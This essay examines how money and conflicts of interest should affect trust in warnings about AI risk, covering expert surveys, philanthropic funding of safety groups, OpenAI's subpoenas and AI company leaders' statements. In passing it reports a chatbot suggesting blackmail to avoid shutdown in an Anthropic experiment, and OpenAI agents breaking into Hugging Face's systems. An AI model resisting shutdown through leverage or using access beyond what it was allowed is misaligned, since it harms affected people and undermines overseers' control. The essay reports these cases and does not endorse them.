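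Reassurances, unlike warnings, are weaker evidence when they come from an expert who earns money by staying quiet. He gives them 97% of the time when the risk is low, but also 70% of the time when it is high, so his reassurance only lowers the listener's belief that the risk is high to about 7%. The same reassurance from someone who makes a living by warning would lower it to about 1%. A listener who discounts a safety campaigner's warnings because of her salary should, for the same reason, listen closely when she says that a particular system is harmless.

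The result depends heavily on how often the expert would warn about a risk that wasn't there. If the expert who earns money by warning would do this 40% of the time instead of 60%, her warning would raise the listener's belief to 21%. If she would do it 90% of the time, the listener's belief would rise only to 10.5%. A critic who calls her warning worthless because of her funding is in effect claiming that she would warn about a nonexistent risk close to 95% of the time. The critic could check this against her record. If she has tested ten AI systems and reported that six were harmless, she doesn't warn about everything.

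Participants in the foot-powder experiments may therefore have reacted too strongly to the consulting fee, since they reacted to it about as strongly as to fabricated data. A fabricated result gives a reader no evidence, so its likelihood ratio is 1. A scientist who takes a fee may favor the company and still be unlikely to recommend a powder that plainly doesn't work.

Expertise also affects the calculation. Somebody with no stake and little knowledge might warn 55% of the time if the risk were high and 45% of the time if it were not. Such a warning would raise the listener's belief from 10% to 12%, less than the interested expert's warning does. On a subject where the people who know most also have the largest stakes, a listener who trusts only speakers with no stake may learn very little.

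### Buying, selecting and amplifying

A funder can shape what the public hears in three ways. It can buy a claim by paying people to say something they would not otherwise have said, select people who already hold a view and give them jobs, or amplify such people by paying for press officers, travel and advertising. The calculation above mostly describes buying, because in it the money changes how likely the expert is to warn. When a funder selects or amplifies, every speaker may be sincere and say what they would have said unpaid, but the audience can still get a false idea of how many experts agree.

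Suppose 100 experts have studied the risk separately. If the risk is high, 80 of them think so, and if it is low, 20 do. A viewer starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. A wealthy donor who is worried about AI then finds ten experts who share the worry and pays to put them on television. The donor could have found ten in either case, so a viewer who knows how they were chosen should stay at 10%. If she had instead picked ten of the 100 at random and all ten had warned of a high risk, she should have become almost certain, because that result is more than a million times as likely if the risk is high as if it is low. Even though the ten experts on television are sincere, their appearance doesn't show her how many of the 100 agree with them.

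Selection can happen without any money. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event. Before the event began, they put the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at 50.5% on average. AI researchers who answered a very similar question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey averaged 16.2%. Changes in the wording and the two years between the surveys could explain some of the difference, but people who choose to attend an event about extinction are presumably more worried than most.

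Speakers who share a funder may also influence one another, or all repeat what one person told them. Goldman shows why this reduces the value of their agreement. Call the two experts X and Y, and let H be the hypothesis that the risk is high. The likelihood ratio of their two warnings together is:

[P(X warns, if H) ÷ P(X warns, if not H)] × [P(Y warns, if X does and H) ÷ P(Y warns, if X does and not H)]

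If Y repeats whatever X says, both probabilities in the second bracket are 100%, so the bracket equals 1 and Y's warning adds no evidence to X's. The same is true if Y follows X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong, because 80 ÷ 80 is also 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. His examples include a guru's devoted followers and people who pass on the same rumor.

Y's warning adds evidence to X's if Y would sometimes have caught X's mistake. Y might have run a separate experiment, or looked for objections to X's reasons and found answers to them. Experts with the same funder can meet this condition, so warnings from ten of them may count as anything from zero to ten independent warnings.

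Listeners can rarely tell which case they are in, and even a modest suspicion makes a large difference. Suppose ten experts with one funder all warn about AI. The listener thinks there is an 80% chance that they reached their views separately, each as likely to warn as an expert with no stake (80% if the risk is high, 20% if it is low). She thinks there is a 20% chance that one such expert formed the view and the funder made sure the other nine repeated it. Ten separate experts would all warn by mistake only about once in ten million times, so hearing ten warnings should make her much more suspicious of a common line. Her belief that the risk is high should rise from 10% to about 41%. One neutral expert would have raised it to 31%, and two independent ones to 64%, so the ten together count for somewhat more than one neutral expert and less than two.

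In this example, the ten experts would be far more convincing if one of them disagreed, because a funder who imposed a common line would not have allowed the dissent. Real funders may tolerate a dissenter or two, so the effect would be weaker in practice. But a listener who wants to know whether a donor's grantees think for themselves could reasonably start by looking for public disagreements among them.

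The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that listeners should treat experts as independent unless they have a reason not to, so they could just count how many experts are on each side. Goldman replies that people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person, and that novices can know this. He also warns that a whole field can exaggerate the strength of its evidence to attract funding, and that outsiders will find this hard to detect. When that happens, the experts an outsider would consult to check a claim may share the bias.

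### Whether people without the stake say the same

When a listener suspects that money has influenced a warning, the best response is to ask people who don't have that stake. In the calculation above, suppose the listener has just heard a warning from the expert who earns money by warning, and her estimate is 15%. Her estimate should rise to 41% if an expert with no stake agrees, and fall to 4% if that expert disagrees. Once she has a neutral answer, the interested expert's funding makes much less difference.

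Alexander applies this test to the suspicion that AI companies talk up the danger for profit. He argues that experts outside the big companies are just as concerned, citing mainly the 2024 survey. According to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, everyone who took part had published at a top AI venue. Alexander says that most were academics with no company affiliation. On the question he cites, a majority gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the same survey, 72% said that AI safety research should have a higher priority.

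Concern was similarly common in the previous round. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that in 2023, 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

The respondents have their own stakes, since nearly all of them presumably make a living from AI research and a public backlash could mean fewer grants, students and job offers. Some who work on safety might gain. On balance their interests probably favor reassurance, which makes their concern more convincing. But one reply among 1,580 will hardly affect anyone's funding, so a survey answer is not much of a statement against interest, and dishonesty is unlikely for the same reason. Respondents in 2023 received about $50, which gave them a reason to take part but not to exaggerate. AI Impacts found that respondents in industry and in academia both gave a median of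 at least 5% that year. Their answers might have differed if working for a company made researchers much more or less worried.

The organizers' interests have attracted more criticism than the respondents'. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the 2023 survey for how it framed the extinction question and for its links to effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity's existence. This is a "follow the money" argument about a survey, and it has the same limits. An organizer's leanings are a reason to check who took part and how the questions were worded. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to different versions of the extinction question, and the median answer to each was 5% or 10%. But a poorly chosen question could make people think harder about extinction than they otherwise would, whichever version they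 saw.

Nonresponse is a more serious problem. Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took the survey. AI Impacts says its other rounds used very similar methods, but the 2024 round had 1,580 respondents, down from 2,778 in 2023, so its response rate was probably lower unless fewer people were contacted. If every researcher who ignored the 2023 survey thought the risk was negligible, the share giving at least 10% would fall from between 38% and 51% to between 6% and 8%. That assumption is extreme, because the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. AI Impacts concedes that people who work on AI safety were probably more likely to respond. But only 10.3% of respondents reported a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and most safety researchers would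 presumably report one.

The survey shows that worry is common among people with no obvious reason to invent it. It is weaker evidence that the worry is correct, because the 1,580 researchers did not all form their views independently. Many will have read the same few papers or heard the same famous colleagues. This applies especially to the respondents who had hardly thought about the subject, so their median of 5% adds little evidence about the danger.

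Researchers also seem willing to support policies that could hurt their own field. Sandle (November 2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* on a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. Some academics may expect such a policy to affect only the large companies, but others would lose consulting work or future jobs.

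Each claim an interested speaker makes needs its own corroboration, since outsiders can agree that AI is dangerous but disagree about when the danger will arrive. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of its experts' forecasts were for much slower progress than AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence implied. A listener could reasonably accept the leaders' claim that the risk is serious, which many outside researchers share, and still discount their timelines.

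Outsiders also get some of their evidence from the companies. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts of when a government would restrict the release of an AI system. Forecasters who expected an early restriction treated Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model as a sign that AI was already dangerous enough to restrict. Their opinion depends partly on Anthropic's, so citing them can't resolve doubts about Anthropic's motives for holding the model back.

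Goldman thinks a speaker's track record may be the best evidence available to a novice. Ordinary people in 2001 couldn't check a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in the street there on that day will be able to. Forecasts about AI become checkable in the same way. In 2025, the median expert on Murphy and colleagues' panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. Most people couldn't check a proof, but they could learn whether mathematicians had accepted it. The earlier such a success comes, the more it suggests that the panel underestimated the pace of progress, although a forecast of 60% by 2040 allows for an early one. An early success would therefore give listeners who had relied on the panel when discounting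 the company leaders' dates a reason to discount them less.

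## Safety organizations funded by philanthropy

Most of the nonprofits that warn about AI depend on donations, and much of the money comes from a few people who made fortunes in technology. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It gives away money mainly for Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that their fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion Coefficient has given away so far. According to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff of its own, so it relies on Coefficient's.

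### Who gives, and how much

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (bringing new people into the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization that will research how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, is due to receive $68 million over three years.

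Coefficient also funds work unrelated to AI. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) reports that Coefficient has committed $4.5 billion for 2026 through 2028 to global health programs recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell.

Most of the other large funders also have ties to AI companies. Tallinn, the Skype founder, gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Macroscopic Ventures, a smaller nonprofit, made about $30 million in grants in 2025 and invested in Anthropic's first two major funding rounds, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. The OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is largely its stake in OpenAI, plans to spend at least $1 billion in a year. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) lists several purposes, including "AI resilience," curing diseases and helping workers.

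### What the big totals add together

Critics often cite a single total for this money. The best-known comes from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has spent years mapping the groups that warn about AI. In her October 2026 map, she adds past grants, transfers and projected commitments to get $2.879 billion.

A total of that size is plausible, since Coefficient's own figures for 2024 to 2026 come to more than $1.5 billion. But the three kinds of money don't measure the same thing. If a donor moves $100 million into a fund, the fund grants $60 million of it to a laboratory, and the donor is expected to give another $200 million later, adding everything gives $360 million, although the laboratory has received only $60 million. Projected money can have influenced what people have said so far only by encouraging those who hope to receive it.

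The total also doesn't show how the money is spent, which matters more to a listener than the amount. It counts a grant for computing time the same as a grant for a television campaign, though only the second pays directly for warnings. It excludes the money that AI companies and investors spend arguing the other way.

A report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, is much less careful. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, from the technology blog Pixel Envy, quotes a *New York Post* article about the report. The article says that a network centered on Coefficient has spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged $37.8 billion more. Pixel Envy calls the article deceptive, and the figures support the complaint, since the article also says that only $611 million, about a tenth of the $5.9 billion, went to candidates, political groups and AI safety organizations.

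The $37.8 billion matches an early 2026 estimate in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* of what Anthropic's seven co-founders would give away if they kept their promise to donate 80% of their wealth. They promised the money to charity in general, so the figure is probably not an estimate of AI safety funding, and some of the money may well go to other causes, such as malaria nets.

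### The critics' strongest cases

Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Politico was concerned that the network would push fears of an AI apocalypse ahead of other problems and might benefit the leading AI companies connected to it.

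This charge is serious because lawmakers expect their own staff to work for them. A senator knows roughly how much to discount a lobbyist's warning about AI, but the same warning from a fellow in the senator's own office may sound like neutral advice, especially if nobody else there understands the subject. The arrangement was not new, since Congress has long accepted scientists paid by scientific societies. But a fellowship that recruits from one movement can leave an office with only one view of the risk, even if nobody tells the fellows what to say.

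According to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), David Sacks claimed in November 2025 that public distrust of AI was the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that had received more than $1 billion from Moskovitz, Tallinn and other donors. He cited Weiss-Blatt's research and a poll in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He took the gap as evidence that "propaganda money" had changed American opinion.

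The poll can't show that, because China and the United States differ in many other ways, including what people may safely say about a technology the government promotes. The money is also a poor explanation for the result because little of it was aimed at the public. In April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported that donors had mostly tried to convince elite institutions for the past decade. Research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers who work on AI safety, found that the public still ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI, behind job losses and harm to relationships. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made a similar point to Roytburg, saying that people worry about cheating, bias and jobs rather than the dangers the billionaires talk about.

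Sacks would have a better case today, because safety groups have started to pay for public attention. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported on the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week program in Berkeley, California, for about a dozen online creators. Most fellows were new to the vocabulary of AI safety, and they had to devote 60% of their content during the program to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects to make AI safety content and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month.

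Payment can increase the reach of a warning without making it any more likely to be true. ControlAI, a British campaign group, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while one video it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million, about 200 times as many.

The evidence that money changes what creators believe is weaker. The 60% rule covered workplace automation as well as catastrophe, and one of the fellows, Janet Oganah, posts mainly about jobs. Hank Green, a science broadcaster who made a paid post for ControlAI, says he still leans toward thinking the idea that AI would kill everyone is silly. But viewers can't tell how many other creators would have chosen the subject without the money.

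Creators also have an incentive to attract viewers, whoever funds them. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid a shutdown. After the video flopped, he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper, and it got 10 million views.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

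During its court battle with Musk, OpenAI used subpoenas, which are legal orders to provide evidence, to ask who was funding its critics. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits that had criticized the company had received them, and that OpenAI had suggested Musk might be behind some of the groups. The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reported that OpenAI demanded that the Midas Project, Johnston's watchdog group, disclose every source of its funding, including when and how much each donor gave.

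thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, reproduces an account by Nathan Calvin of Encode, a nonprofit that works on AI policy. A sheriff's deputy knocked on Calvin's door at dinnertime with a subpoena that asked for his private communications about SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblowers at AI companies. Calvin believes OpenAI used the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, OpenAI's Jason Kwon replied that the company was preserving evidence and looking for conflicts of interest, and that using a sheriff was standard procedure. The Decoder also reported that OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary accused the groups of dodging the question of "who is really funding them".

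It was reasonable to ask whether Musk funded the groups, since warnings from a nonprofit he secretly paid to attack a competitor would deserve much less weight. But the groups denied taking money from him. The closest connection seems to be indirect. Encode has received money from the Future of Life Institute, where Musk is an adviser, according to an article on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. By that standard, OpenAI would be part of Moskovitz's network. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) reports that he and Tuna gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit arm in 2017.

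The subpoenas may also have made funding harder to trace, because donors who see a company demand names, dates and amounts have a reason to give anonymously, even if they have nothing to hide. Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit* says that some of the groups reported insurers refusing to cover them.

### Three replies to the critics

Defenders of the safety organizations often reply that the grants are public. This is largely true of Coefficient, which publishes a grants database, and critics could hardly map the funding without such records. But the *AI safety funder bulletin*, which counts Coefficient's public grants, says the total of Coefficient's nonpublic grants is unknown.

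Even a complete database would help only people who look at it, and someone scrolling through videos is unlikely to search a funder's website for a creator's name. Disclosure is more useful next to the claim. Transformer's article on Anthropic donations discloses in the text that Coefficient is the publication's main funder and that Longview Philanthropy, another possible recipient of Anthropic money, has donated to Transformer's publisher. Readers can then take these connections into account, although experiments with advisers suggest that they may adjust by too much or too little.

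If funders chose people who were already worried about AI, they did not bribe them into that view. Ladish, for example, left Anthropic in 2022 to do research that could help policymakers and later founded the nonprofit Palisade Research. He is now a prominent speaker on AI catastrophe. But choosing people who agree with the funder can mislead an audience about how many experts share their view.

The reply also doesn't fit the Frame fellows who were new to the subject, and it fits less well as Coefficient moves from choosing groups to creating them. Coefficient says that part of its job is to help create organizations it thinks should exist but don't, and that it has encouraged grantees to bring it bigger plans. The founders of these groups may still be sincere, but without Coefficient there would be fewer of them and they would speak less often.

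Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that he was a bit skeptical of its focus on issues like AI when he joined more than a decade ago to work on global health. He now says its early bets on AI look prescient. Progress in AI may have convinced him, but ten years among colleagues who worried about AI may have too, and he probably couldn't say how much each contributed.

Defenders also argue that safety staff could earn more in industry. For technical researchers, this is a strong answer to the suspicion that they are motivated by money, especially now that AI companies' share prices have risen. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $1.5 trillion in November. If an engineer gave up $1 million in Anthropic shares in February to join a nonprofit, those shares would have been worth almost $4 million by November, ignoring dilution from new shares.

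The argument that accepting lower pay shows sincerity is much weaker for people whom AI companies weren't trying to hire. A campaigner, video maker or policy fellow may be earning as much at a safety organization as they could elsewhere. For researchers, the pay gap is narrowing, because Coefficient says it wants grantees to consider higher salaries to compete for top talent. Higher pay may attract better researchers, but it makes their choice of employer weaker evidence of sincerity. Even a researcher who accepts a low salary could be biased.

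### When the donors own AI shares

Some of the donors' wealth depends on the companies that the organizations warn about. Fortune reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle to fund more giving with the returns. Bass (2026), a critic writing on X, calls for a congressional investigation, citing his own figures that Good Ventures now holds more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock and that this is most of its portfolio. Chen (2026), a friendlier observer, writes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Tallinn and Moskovitz are probably "pretty leveraged into AI".

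After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two outside organizations to analyze the incident. One was Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient helped to start. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, published that September, argues that scrutiny of the leading AI companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that the money for it will rise and fall with those companies' share prices.

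Most of TNW's figures hold up, with some qualifications:

| TNW's figure | What other sources show |
|---|---|
| Redwood received $36,566,000 in November 2025 | Smith also gives $36 million. Coefficient has since recommended more than $70 million over two years |
| AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy | This assumes that donors pay out 10% a year of an estimated $370 billion, which would be $37 billion. Berger described what would happen if they did |
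| Coefficient will give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it for global health | Its commitments of $1 billion for global health, over $1 billion for AI and over $150 million for biosecurity already exceed this. TNW may be counting only money paid out |
| The new money depends on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public | KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic did so on 19 November. OpenAI has put off its own sale |

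TNW reported in its headline that Berger "expects" the $40 billion, but he told Smith that "we have basically no idea" how much would come through Coefficient, because Anthropic's donors are individuals who will decide for themselves. If Anthropic's co-founders still own as many shares as Transformer assumed, their pledge would be worth about $150 billion at the November valuation, four times the earlier estimate.

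However, TNW describes the future more than the present. Coefficient's money so far has come overwhelmingly from Facebook shares, so a collapse in Anthropic's share price wouldn't have undone the grants that built Redwood. TNW also says that a fall in AI shares would cut the budget for scrutiny just when the need for it grew. That would be true if a terrible accident caused the fall, but if the cause was that AI had turned out to be less capable than investors hoped, there would be less to scrutinize. A commenter on Chen's questions suggests that safety funding would be worth much less in that case.

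### Which way the shares pull

A donor's AI shares could lead a safety organization to exaggerate the danger or play it down, and critics usually assume it will exaggerate. Bass thinks Anthropic's success pays for more warnings, which make its products look powerful and make regulatory capture easier. But shareholders would lose money from a long pause in AI development, so it is at least as plausible that the organization would play down the danger.

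A safety organization loses little funding if its criticism lowers the price of its donor's AI shares. Suppose a donor owns $8 billion of shares in an AI company and gives away 10% of their value each year, or $800 million, of which one safety organization gets $20 million. The organization publishes a damning report, and the company's value falls by 1%. The donor loses $80 million and gives away $8 million less that year. If every grant shrinks by the same percentage, the organization loses $200,000. But if the report annoys the donor enough to end the grant, the organization loses $20 million, a hundred times as much. It therefore has much more reason to care about the donor's opinions than about the share price.

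A donor who worries about AI and owns part of an AI company presumably wants to hear that AI is dangerous and that the company's approach to it is sensible. An organization that leaned toward this view would emphasize the danger but favor mild remedies. It might also be harder on the company's rivals. Redwood helped investigate OpenAI while its funder's main donors had a stake in Anthropic, although a scandal at one AI company can easily hurt the others.

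Some insiders see signs of this slant. Kokotajlo told The Philadelphia Inquirer that safety advocates don't raise the alarm to help AI companies, but that many risk being "too cozy" with them and too reluctant to propose solutions that would hurt them. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Her group wants to stop the development of advanced AI, so a refusal is what one would expect if the slant exists. But she is also a disappointed applicant, and Coefficient could have turned her down because it thinks a pause is unwise or her methods don't work.

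*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article by itbb, examines SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on how they manage risk. SaferAI's main funder, Tallinn, also led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board. itbb objects to this arrangement but concedes that three downgrades suggest the ratings "are not simply friendly".

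An endorsement from an organization with donors like these adds little when Anthropic supports the same rules. The organization's call for a ban that would cost its donors billions deserves more weight, because making it puts the organization's grants at risk.

### What organizations do about it

The simplest precaution is to refuse money from people with a stake in the work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It said it has been stricter in practice and has turned donations down. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer and pays reporters to work in other newsrooms, refuses donations from companies that develop the most advanced AI and from their employees.

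Other groups have looser rules. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on donations from those companies' employees when Transformer checked in early 2026. Such donations could soon create conflicts of interest. Anthropic's safety policy requires outside reviewers of its claims to have no financial interest in the company, but Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, has noted that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the kinds of nonprofits that might do the reviewing.

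A safety organization that refuses money from AI companies can still have donors who own shares in them. Recusal, in which a person with a conflict of interest takes no part in a decision, doesn't solve this problem either. A grantmaker married to an Anthropic executive can stay out of a decision about a grant that affects Anthropic. But if the foundation itself owns Anthropic shares, the colleagues who make the decision also work for an organization with a stake in the company.

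Coefficient has taken a step toward removing that kind of stake. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announced in October that the foundation will receive any shares Coefficient gets from investing in AI and biosecurity companies, to keep Coefficient's policy work "credibly independent". A malaria charity is a good recipient because it has no views on AI regulation. But the commitment covers future shares, so it doesn't address the Anthropic stake that Moskovitz and Tuna already had.

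The best-known individual case is Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. In 2024 the organization's political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophes. Hendrycks had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety flaws. Critics pointed out that SB 1047 could bring Gray Swan customers, since the bill would require outside audits of developers' compliance. That July, Hendrycks announced that he was giving up his shares and challenged the venture capitalists opposing the bill to do the same.

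Giving up the shares was a costly signal, and it answered the charge that Hendrycks supported the bill to enrich himself through Gray Swan. It doesn't seem to have won over the bill's opponents. Many had argued that the bill would slow innovation and harm developers who share their models freely, and those arguments didn't depend on what he owned. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, objecting mainly that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

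Later precautions have had no more visible effect on critics. METR refuses company money, but Bass still wrote in September 2026 that it was "on Anthropic's payroll". His argument had moved from direct payments to the donors' shares, and then to the complaint that everyone involved belongs to the same community, which no rule about donations could fix. Four weeks after Coefficient's promise to the malaria charity, the socialist magazine Jacobin argued in *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) that effective altruists' money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. That fairly describes much of the growth in AI grants, but hardly the $4.5 billion for global health.

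Committed critics are the hardest people to persuade, so their reaction is a poor test of whether these precautions work. Nobody seems to have measured the effect on undecided people, such as a legislator who is unsure about a bill and learns that its sponsor has sold his shares.

Some of the critics' complaint would remain even if every organization adopted METR's rules, because so much of the money comes from one place. In an October 2025 post quoted by Transformer, Coefficient admitted to holding "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asked other donors to "correct our blind spots". The donors most likely to respond are Anthropic's employees, many of whom share Coefficient's worldview and nearly all of whom presumably own shares in an AI company.

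## AI company leaders who warn about their own product

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. If the head of a car company said something similar about cars, he would clearly be speaking against his own interest. Whether an AI warning hurts the company depends on who hears it. A parent may decide against buying a chatbot subscription, but an investor may conclude that Anthropic has built something extremely powerful, and a senator may conclude that the law should let only careful companies build it. Worried engineers may want to work at Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because of some responsible practice it was known for.

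### How a warning could pay

Critics mostly allege three hidden benefits: warnings advertise the product, distract from present harms, or lead to regulatory capture.

Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) makes the best case that warnings work as advertising. Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, accepts that the danger may be real. He argues that the warnings help to sell AI anyway, "intentional or not", because companies seeking enormous sums from investors need a product that seems worth the money, and nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilization. A manager who believes AI is that powerful will easily believe it can do routine work such as answering emails. Serazio also notes that the open letter of March 2023, in which Musk and others called for a pause, came before hundreds of billions of dollars of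 investment. That order of events proves little, since ChatGPT was already very popular and would presumably have attracted investors without the letter.

Some critics call warnings about extinction a distraction because coverage of them leaves less room for harms that are already happening. Researchers including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender made this argument against the 2023 letter, pointing to the exploitation of workers and the use of people's data without permission. Experiments on AI narratives with 10,800 participants are evidence against this, because reading about extinction did not make people less concerned about immediate harms. But lawmakers have limited time for AI, and experiments on readers don't measure how lawmakers spend it.

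The most common charge is regulatory capture, and several prominent people in the industry have made it. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large technology companies were stoking fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. He thought lobbyists were using that fear to argue for laws that would badly damage open-source developers.

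The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had made a fuller version of this argument that June in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed it from the economist Bruce Yandle, who wrote about American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers supported them because the laws closed the legal competition for a day. Andreessen compares people who sincerely fear AI to the Baptists, and company heads who would profit from a government-protected cartel to the bootleggers. He thinks the bootleggers usually get the law they want because the Baptists are naive about politics. His argument could hold even if most people who warn about AI are entirely honest.

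In October 2025, after Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay that recommended "appropriate fear" of AI, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that the company was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that hurt start-ups. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, replied a week later that the company had supported an exemption in SB 53, the California law, for companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue. This is a good answer about start-ups, at least for that law, but Anthropic could still gain from a rule that burdens only large companies if its large rivals had to do more to comply.

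### What the leaders said before they had companies

Alexander's main reply is that the leaders held these fears before they had AI products to sell. In October 2013, when Amodei didn't work in technology, he took part in a debate about superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the danger. Musk compared developing AI to summoning a demon in 2014. In February 2015, about ten months before he helped launch OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

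Amodei's proposed remedy is also older than Anthropic. Alexander quotes a 2017 podcast in which Amodei, then an OpenAI employee, said he hoped AI organizations could learn to cooperate on safety. Amodei hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed to OpenAI's executives a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley told the *New Yorker* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how they would raise more money and win. Brockman apparently did not see Amodei's idea as a way to make money.

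This is strong evidence against dishonesty. Amodei can't have invented his fear in 2013 to raise the price of shares that didn't exist.

An AI company leader's warning about their own product is weak evidence against bias. People who expected AI to remain a modest tool had little reason to found companies to build superintelligence, so the founders of such companies would tend to be alarmed whether or not the danger was real.

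The early record also supports only the general fear. It doesn't support a specific forecast, such as Amodei's about a swarm of AI agents, or show whether a particular law is well designed.

A sincere belief can help a business too, because a founder who thinks he is building the most powerful technology in history will probably persuade investors better than one who is pretending. Nothing Alexander has found in the archives therefore refutes Serazio's argument, or most of Andreessen's.

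### Whether the alleged plots would work

Alexander also argues that if the plots were real, they would be "incredibly dumb". The history of the airline industry gives him some support. *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) describes research by the historian Richard Popp, who found that airlines in the 1930s already avoided any hint of danger in their advertisements, including mountains, night flights, large bodies of water and maintenance work. Pan Am abandoned this practice in the 1980s and advertised its security during a wave of threats against transatlantic flights. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its planes over Lockerbie in Scotland, killing 270 people. Gioino concludes that naming a fear about yourself is worse than saying nothing, and that Amodei's constant talk of safety makes the whole industry seem unsafe.

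The Pan Am story is weak evidence that reminding customers of danger hurts sales, because a bombing would have frightened passengers away whatever the advertisements had said. The airlines' decades of silence are better evidence, because they had a lot of money at stake and judged that mentioning danger was bad for sales.

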